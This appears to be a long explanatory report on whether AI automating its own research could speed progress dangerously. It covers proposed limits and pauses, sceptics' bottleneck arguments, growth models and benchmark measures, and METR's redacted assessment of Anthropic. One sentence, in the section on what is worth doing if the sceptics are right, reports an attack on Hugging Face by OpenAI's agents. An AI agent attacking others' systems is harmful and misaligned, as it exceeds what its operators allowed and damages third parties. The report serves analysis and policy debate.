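Slowing AI research could delay cures and economic growth. If a limit delayed by six months an AI-discovered treatment for a disease that kills a million people a year, about 500,000 people would die who might have lived. Supporters of a limit have to weigh those deaths against the risks they hope to avoid.

They answer that most of AI's benefit comes from using it, and a well-designed limit would leave more chips for that. A hospital, for example, gains nothing from a model that a company uses only to build the next one. Fist and colleagues added that lasting progress may depend on safety. This reply is persuasive for a short slowdown in which companies move their chips to other work, but weaker for a long pause, which would also deprive people of models that could solve problems existing ones cannot.

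### Secret work and less careful states

A company or state could sign an agreement and continue its research in secret. If AI did all the research, Cotra's model implies that a project with 6 per cent of a company's chips would advance at about 6 per cent of the speed it could reach with all of them. That is too slow to win an open race, but during a long halt the secret project would be the only one advancing, and each improvement in efficiency would let it run more AI researchers. A limit that lets everyone continue at a moderate pace leaves less to gain from cheating than a complete halt does.

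If only one side slows down, it can lose its lead even if nobody cheats. Suppose American companies were eight months ahead, as Fist and colleagues estimated in August, and made six months' progress each year while Chinese companies made twelve. The lead would be gone in 16 months. Roll Call reports that, for this reason, some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, and Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

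Until such an agreement exists, a limit could still prevent a dangerous acceleration while letting companies progress at their normal pace. An American company with automated research would then lose ground only if a rival also sped up. Chinese progress also depends partly on copying American models, so slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to copy. These replies don't help much if China automates its own research while American companies obey a strict limit. The United States would then have to choose between lifting the limit and possibly falling behind.

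### When the limit ends

Factories would keep making chips during a pause. If a company's stock of chips tripled each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, it would have nine times as many after a two-year pause. It could then immediately train a far larger model and run nine times as many AI researchers, so progress after the pause might be faster than it would have been during those two years without a pause.

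Officials could lift the limit in stages, for instance by allowing companies to at most double the size of their largest training run every six months. They could also restrict new data centres, as Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in their moratorium bill, but this would also take computing power away from medicine and business. A later burst would be less dangerous if companies had meanwhile built strong security and learned to understand their models. Amodei made the same point in September when he wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". If companies spent a pause mainly collecting chips, it could leave everyone worse off.

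### Who would hold the power

A government able to stop dangerous research could also stop research by companies it disliked, or exempt its own military. Large companies might use the rules against new competitors that can't afford the same lawyers and inspections. In June Amodei proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Monitoring hardware in every advanced chip might also stay in place after the emergency that justified it had ended.

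Casar replies that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. Legislators could also make the powers harder to abuse by letting companies appeal to a court, making the law expire unless Congress renews it, and applying it to government projects too. Inspectors who learn only whether a company has complied are less able to steal its secrets or steer its research. Fist and colleagues wanted verification technology partly because governments that cannot check a narrow rule are likely to impose a broad one. They acknowledged that foreign governments might distrust equipment developed under American leadership, but thought speed mattered more than winning them over first.

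## The case that bottlenecks will limit the speed-up

Limiting AI research is worthwhile only if the research would otherwise speed up dangerously. Many researchers doubt that it will, though few expect AI progress to stop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

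### From automated tasks to faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in September 2026 that people are too quick to treat the automation of research tasks as a sign of faster progress or a coming intelligence explosion. He made this argument after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research Claude was doing.

Narayanan's main precedent is programming. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, companies would produce vastly more software and no longer need engineers. Many companies have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over whatever people understand well enough to write down as a task, and people keeping the work between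 the tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

He also points to a paradox in science as a whole, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. A company can count its experiments straight away, but may learn only years later which of them mattered. If researchers all rely on similar AI models, their ideas may also become more alike.

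The programming precedent is weaker than it looks, because AI companies can measure some of their results quickly. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, the company knows within weeks. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, published after Narayanan wrote, also suggests that automation can speed up progress, though it leaves open whether faster progress leads to an explosion.

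### What research needs besides researchers

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that a software intelligence explosion was unlikely to continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency (cited in Davidson and Houlden, 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*).

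Research is also hard to divide. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many cars, but two research teams that do the same work discover the same thing twice. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that economists' models had left out this constraint. Progress might speed up once and then stay at the new speed, unless AI also finds better ways to split up research and combine the results.

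The remaining ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that steady progress in industries from farming to computer chips has required ever more research effort. Naam thinks companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best-known philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion assume sustained growth without enough evidence for it.

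AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. By Amdahl's law, if one process uses half of the compute in a training run, making that process 100 times as efficient makes the whole run not quite twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

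Nathan Lambert accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving AI, but denies that this leads to a fast take-off. Two members of Cunningham's group were less sure in a July note for METR. They listed shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

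### Resilience as the better policy

Even if AI improved very quickly in the laboratory, its effects on the rest of the world might come slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this argument (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as electricity did, through a long process in which people invent methods, turn them into products and reorganise their work around them. They still expect the change to be large, and compare AI to the industrial revolution. Each stage of the process has its own speed limit. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, gives the example of self-driving cars. Their makers can correct failures only after they happen on real roads, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

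These limits do more to protect jobs than to protect lives, because criminals can use AI in attacks without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this point in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They propose responding to misuse with resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society so that attacks do less harm, for example by repairing software flaws faster and improving detection of new diseases.

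They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, such as barring companies from releasing models that the government considers too dangerous. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They mainly compare AI to nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked as well as it has partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since its core techniques are widely known and rival states can match the leading models within months. A policy that depends on keeping AI scarce could therefore fail all at once.

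This is a good argument against keeping a finished ability secret for years, but a weaker one against limiting the speed of research, because a few months may be what defenders need. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Resilience also takes time to build, so it works best if the sceptics are right that progress will not speed up much.

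In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through self-improving AI. He took that possibility seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". In September he added that it is good that research needs people, because this gives them points at which to oversee the work. He thought a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, would be a better target for regulation than training compute or superintelligence. His view on this point is close to that of people who want to ban such loops.

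### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Both sides can state much of their disagreement in terms of one number, r. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the work researchers have put in so far. Software here includes new abilities as well as efficiency. A low r means improvements quickly become harder to find.

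Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. It starts with 1,000, and they take a month to achieve the first doubling.

If r is 2, total effort has to grow 1.41-fold (the square root of 2) for software to double, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes about 71 per cent (1.41 ÷ 2) as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling of software, so twice as many researchers have four times as much work and need twice as long.

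| Doubling | AI researchers | Work at r = 2 (researcher-months) | Time at r = 2 | Work at r = 0.5 (researcher-months) | Time at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 days | 1,000 | 30 days |
| Second | 2,000 | 1,414 | 21 days | 4,000 | 60 days |
| Third | 4,000 | 2,000 | 15 days | 16,000 | 120 days |
| Fourth | 8,000 | 2,828 | 11 days | 64,000 | 240 days |
| Fifth | 16,000 | 4,000 | 8 days | 256,000 | 480 days |

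The five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, take about 12 weeks at r = 2 and two and a half years at r = 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at a constant pace if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

At r = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 102 days. That cannot happen, so r would have to fall as software approached its physical limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

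Trammell's point about dividing research means that doubling times would shrink more slowly. If doubling the number of AI researchers raised their output by only 41 per cent, each doubling of software at r = 2 would take 84 per cent as long as the last, instead of 71 per cent.

Progress that is slowing can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson worked through a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling again takes one month. Each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year. They thought this might be similar to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all of the company's research.

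### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson relied mainly on estimates from Epoch AI and added a rough one of their own for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (plausible range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
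| Learning video games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition because it is the field closest to today's leading AI. They then raised the estimate because better prompting, tools and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and because the data mostly leave out new abilities. Each adjustment could as much as double the estimate. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

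The evidence is thin. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in how good they were. Its image-recognition data cover the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Eth and Davidson's estimate for algorithms in general divides a 28 per cent yearly improvement by 7 per cent yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advised readers to take it "with an especially large grain of salt".

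The most serious weakness of these estimates is that researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from the additional experiments they could run. Growing compute also gave researchers new algorithms to find, because nobody had yet looked for ones that work only at the new scale. With hardware fixed, the easy discoveries might run out sooner. Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to about 0.5 to 2 for this reason, so their range includes both an intelligence explosion and progress that slows down.

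Cunningham and colleagues used newer figures that count chips as research effort too. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. If the stock of chips then stopped growing and labour counted for half of research, as in Cotra's simple model, r would be only 0.5. But they also cite an estimate that counts everything that makes models better and puts the yearly gain in efficiency at tenfold. With that estimate, the same calculation gives an r just above 1. People can therefore disagree about whether an explosion is possible just because they use different estimates of how fast software has been improving.

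### Whether more labour can replace experiments

The halving in that calculation depends on an assumption about how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists describe this with a number called ρ (rho). If ρ is above zero, enough labour can replace compute. If it is zero, as in Cotra's model, more labour always helps, but each addition helps less. If it is below zero, adding labour without more compute soon stops helping, just as hiring more drivers does without more lorries.

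A negative ρ puts a ceiling on the speed-up from labour alone. When labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32-fold at ρ = −0.2, fourfold at −0.5 and twofold at −1. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson quotes Epoch AI's argument that, in such cases, an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". But Davidson set his danger threshold at a threefold speed-up, far below a 32-fold ceiling, so the sceptics' case holds only if ρ is well below zero.

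*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can replace compute in AI research. It uses data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute as relative prices changed. One version of the model suggests that labour can replace compute, and the other suggests that it mostly cannot.

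The first version counts all research compute. The second measures compute relative to the size of the leading models, assuming that researchers learn what they need only from experiments near full size. Suppose a company's chips increase tenfold while the compute needed for one leading model increases twentyfold. The company can then run only half as many full-size experiments. Its spending supports a different conclusion in each version. In the first, compute became cheaper and the company bought more of it, as it would if compute could replace staff. In the second, each useful experiment became more expensive and the company paid anyway, as it would if experiments had no substitute.

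The speed-up depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson pointed out that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment began and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size.

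However, it is easier to predict how a familiar method will perform at a larger scale than to learn whether a new one will work there. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If some gains appear only at large scale, a company that runs only small experiments will miss them.

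More recent work has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, companies could use AI labour in the experiment, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

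### The time it takes to train a model

Training a leading model can take months, and a company can't use the new model until it is finished, however many AI researchers it has. If each generation could improve on the last by only a limited amount, three generations a year would not produce an intelligence explosion.

Eth and Davidson replied that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If training takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient, the company could shorten the run to 20 days and still put ten times as much effective compute into the new model. Meanwhile, it could improve finished models with better tools, better prompting and short rounds of extra training. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, but acknowledged that these approaches might not be enough.

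The philosopher Toby Ord made the sceptics' point more precise in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He showed that progress can become infinite in a finite time, as it does in the simple formula at r = 2, only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. With a fixed interval this cannot happen, however large each generation's gain, but progress could still accelerate. If successive generations improved 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, four months apart, AI would improve 128-fold in a year. Training time therefore rules out the most extreme mathematical case but not other dangerous ones. Ord's result also strengthens the argument for a mandatory wait between generations, which would keep the interval above zero.

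### How large an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden put these uncertainties into a simulation in August 2025. They assumed that a company has just automated all of its AI research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The amount of compute then stays constant, and nobody slows the work down to understand it or check that it is safe. They ran the simulation many times, drawing three uncertain numbers from wide ranges:

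| Input | Range | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress, compared with 2020–24 | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, a list of what automated researchers could do, and a simple economic model |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past software gains and growth in research effort, adjusted for fixed compute and smarter AI |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | A million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold (10⁶ to 10¹⁶) | A comparison with the efficiency of human learning, plus guesses about gains beyond it |

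They also made r fall steadily as software neared its limits, so every simulated explosion eventually ended. In about 60 per cent of cases, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year. In about 40 per cent, those three years of progress took four months or less. Ten years of progress fitted into one year in about 20 per cent of cases, and into four months in about 10 per cent. They thought that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require a major new approach to AI.

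These are years of total progress, including the usual contribution from additional chips. Since Davidson and Houlden attributed half of past progress to software, fitting three years of total progress into one means six years' worth of software progress, which is a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took three years.

The result is less dramatic than the explosion many people fear, but much faster than most sceptics expect. Davidson and Houlden called their model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and had little faith in the exact numbers. They were especially uncertain about the limits of software, and they did not model how AI would find improvements. In practice, compute would probably keep growing, which would speed up progress.

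A sceptic can also reject three of Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. They set ρ at zero, so a shortage of chips slows progress but never caps it. Their 60 per cent figure applies only after full automation, which Narayanan thinks may never come in the sense that matters. They also left out pauses for human review, which a company could choose to keep. Whether people remain a bottleneck therefore depends on company policy as well as technology, and a company in a race has a reason to remove them from the process.

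### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues asked how close AI already is to sustaining its own acceleration while people still do part of the work. They measured AI's ability on the ECI and found that, for the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. By their figures, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At 15 per cent per point, that nearly doubles research output, which is about what it takes to reach the next doubling of efficiency as quickly.

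The estimated gain since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research output by only about half. The loop is roughly three-fifths as strong as it needs to be, though it appears to be getting stronger.

Naam cites the same model but finds a gap of 5 to 10 times. The model can produce either answer because some of its inputs are unknown outside the companies. We can also estimate the loop's strength by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of how much improvements in AI add to the work it does, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 0.15 to 0.3. If running AI takes a tenth of research spending, the loop falls short by 5 to 10 times. If it takes half, the loop comes close to sustaining itself at the top of that range. The share is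 rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by its own models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop might mainly improve AI at tasks with quick, checkable results. This would reduce the economic effects much more than the dangers, since hacking into computers is one such task.

### What is worth doing if the sceptics are right

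Both sides ask for better measurement, which is useful whichever of them is right. Naam says forecasters, possibly including him, have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants more data. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI makes. If the loop is weak, these figures would show it and remove a reason for stricter rules.

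Many of the other proposals address dangers that exist even without an intelligence explosion. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened at the existing pace of progress, so monitoring agents, reporting near misses and protecting whistleblowers would still be worthwhile. Detecting new diseases early and repairing software flaws faster would build the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan want. Protecting models from theft would also remain useful, although the most expensive protection is harder to justify if rivals can match a model within months.

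If the sceptics are right, a promise to stop at a set speed of AI progress would also disrupt little work, apart from false alarms. Progress would probably never reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold, though Davidson's twofold warning might interrupt useful work unnecessarily. A rule that people must approve each important step in building a new model would also slow companies little, because the sceptics expect companies to need those people anyway.

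If bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion, a long pause or a ban on any model able to speed up AI research would be hard to defend. It would delay useful products and take attention from defences against the misuse of models that people already have.

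## Measuring the pace of AI progress

If automated research is speeding up AI progress, new models should be improving faster than before. This is hard to check because ability has no natural unit and companies often keep their newest models private for months. Researchers rely on several rough measures, which gave different results in autumn 2026. The best public models had improved at a steady pace for two years, while internal figures from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a sharp acceleration.

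### Capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Each is useful only for the limited time between when models fail nearly all of it and when they pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a similar index of mathematical ability. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results at once. Because some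 models have taken both old and new tests, researchers can put a model from 2023 on the same scale as one from 2026.

A point on such a scale has no fixed practical meaning. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a different but equally reasonable scale could give a different ratio. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. By that estimate, 14 points a year corresponds roughly to a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, which matches Anthropic's worked example of a normal year.

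The measured pace also depends on which tests an index includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, contains more coding and long practical tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale. Todd thought coding mattered more for AI that improves AI, and so focused more on AECI. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos appeared to make six months of progress on AECI in two months. But when others converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on the industry's trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating.

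### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed human experts on each task and then had models try the same ones. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and few eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. The model itself may take much more or less than an hour on the one-hour tasks.

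METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 revision, found that they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. It attributes the speedup to the growth of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. It also predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

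By then few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and METR often had to guess how long those tasks would take people. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every three and a half months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress, so a change of pace could easily go unnoticed.

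*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's tests of public models and warned that abilities useful for AI research were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

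Designing a good test is part of deciding what research to do, so this supports Narayanan's view that people will keep doing the loosely defined work. However, METR tested only public models, and if every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't show whether models are getting closer to doing it. The continued exponential growth is evidence of a speed-up only if the doubling time is getting shorter.

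### Compute for a fixed ability, and pretraining loss

Davidson's warning sign relies on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, the measure that comes closest to isolating software progress. To measure this directly, a company trains a new model to match an old one and compares the compute each required. This takes chips the company would rather use for a better model. The measure also misses abilities that no older model had.

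Pretraining loss is available much earlier. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. For each word or part of a word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of 1/4 would have an average loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to 1/3 would lower the loss to 1.10.

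Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, that link loss to compute and predict smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute. For example, if each tenfold increase removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, the first cuts it from 1.00 to 0.90 and the second from 0.90 to 0.81.

On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post with its record of how well its models predict the company's own code. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this data that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

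This striking change does not mean that OpenAI's models are gaining abilities seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert loss into ability. A small fall in loss might matter a great deal or hardly at all. A much larger training run or better data could also produce a large fall that does not continue. The test is narrow, and if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in it, later models might predict that code better without being much more capable. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including those from reinforcement learning and better tools.

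### How soon each measure shows a change

A company can see most of these signs well before anyone else. Outsiders have to wait for it to release a model or publish its figures, and then for somebody to run the tests. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity, so it may take some time to measure a new model or may skip it entirely.

| Measure | When the company can see a change | When outsiders can see it |
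|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During the training run | When the company publishes the figures, in OpenAI's case most of a year after the change began |
| Capability index | When it has tested the finished model | After the release of several models that break the old trend |
| Time horizon | When it has tested the finished model, if it has long enough tasks | Some time after release, or never |
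| Compute for a fixed ability | When a cheaper model matches an older one | Rarely, because companies usually keep the figures secret |

An index is slow to reveal a change in pace, even when models are released and tested promptly. Epoch AI calculates a range in which it expects 90 per cent of new record scores to fall if the trend continues. In June 2026 the top of that range was about five points above the trend line. If the pace had doubled that month, from 14 points a year to 28, record scores would have taken about five months to rise above the range. By then, AI would have made as much progress as it would have made in ten months at the old pace.

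### Why public models showed little change

In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the best public score had risen in a straight line for two years, at 14 points a year. Two of the strongest models released in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, each scored about two points below that line. GPT-6 Astra came later and scored 169, within Epoch AI's expected range.

AI progress had sped up before, but probably not because of automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found the same acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, all of which rely heavily on programming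 and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Gains from a new training method can therefore look like a general acceleration if the tests mainly cover the work it improves.

If the whole industry's pace had doubled in October 2025, the best public scores would have been about ten points above the trend line by July 2026. They were not, so any doubling must have been confined to some companies or to models the public did not have.

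Both appear to be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's line follows whichever company leads, and until June 2026 that was usually OpenAI. Claude was about five points behind the line in September 2025 but had caught up by June. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Claude models improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June. If the second period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, the rate is 18. Anthropic therefore sped up even on public evidence, although catching up with a leader may be easier than pushing ahead.

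In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that someone who saw only public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including Anthropic's internal models made that argument hard to maintain. Estimates of the company's speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in September to about 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models were added.

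### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The last of those estimates comes from an assessment that Anthropic let METR carry out inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mainly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

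METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have underestimated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is not real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

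Even a real doubling could have causes other than AI. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

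The speed-up occurred while people were still doing essential work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for the dispute with the sceptics, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

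Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and details of forecasts. METR wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The full version might therefore persuade readers that progress had sped up without establishing why. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

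Other details also limit how independent the assessment was. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

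METR noted that its estimate could be wrong in either direction. For example, automation might be closer than it appeared, or the earlier pace might have been unusually slow. Anthropic's models were also becoming too capable for the benchmarks behind AECI. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster on the tasks it tests, but much weaker evidence of why. It was enough for METR to judge, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold with its mid-July models.

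### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra drew the strongest conclusion from METR's findings, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, but she considered it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

Cotra starts from METR's judgement that AI caused most of the doubling. Her simple economic model then implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, which roughly matches the staff's informal estimate of 12 times. She then assumes that this speed-up keeps growing as models improve. She calls the extrapolation naive and considers the researcher speed-up very uncertain.

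GPT-6 Astra is about 41 ECI points below the level that ptd cited for AI better than top human experts. Closing that gap would take almost three years at 14 points a year, or about a year and a half at 1.9 times that pace. Progress would have to keep accelerating to close it within a year.

How much AI progress accelerates depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. Suppose AI makes one year of old-pace progress in six months at today's doubled pace. If each such step doubled the pace again, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, and the whole series would end within a year. If each step raised the pace by only a fifth, the second would take five months and the third a little over four, so AI would make little more than two years of old-pace progress in the first year. METR's estimate of the average pace over a single year cannot show which case is closer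 to the truth.

### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

In Cotra's model, ideas get harder to find, so AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at double its old pace. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would slow down.

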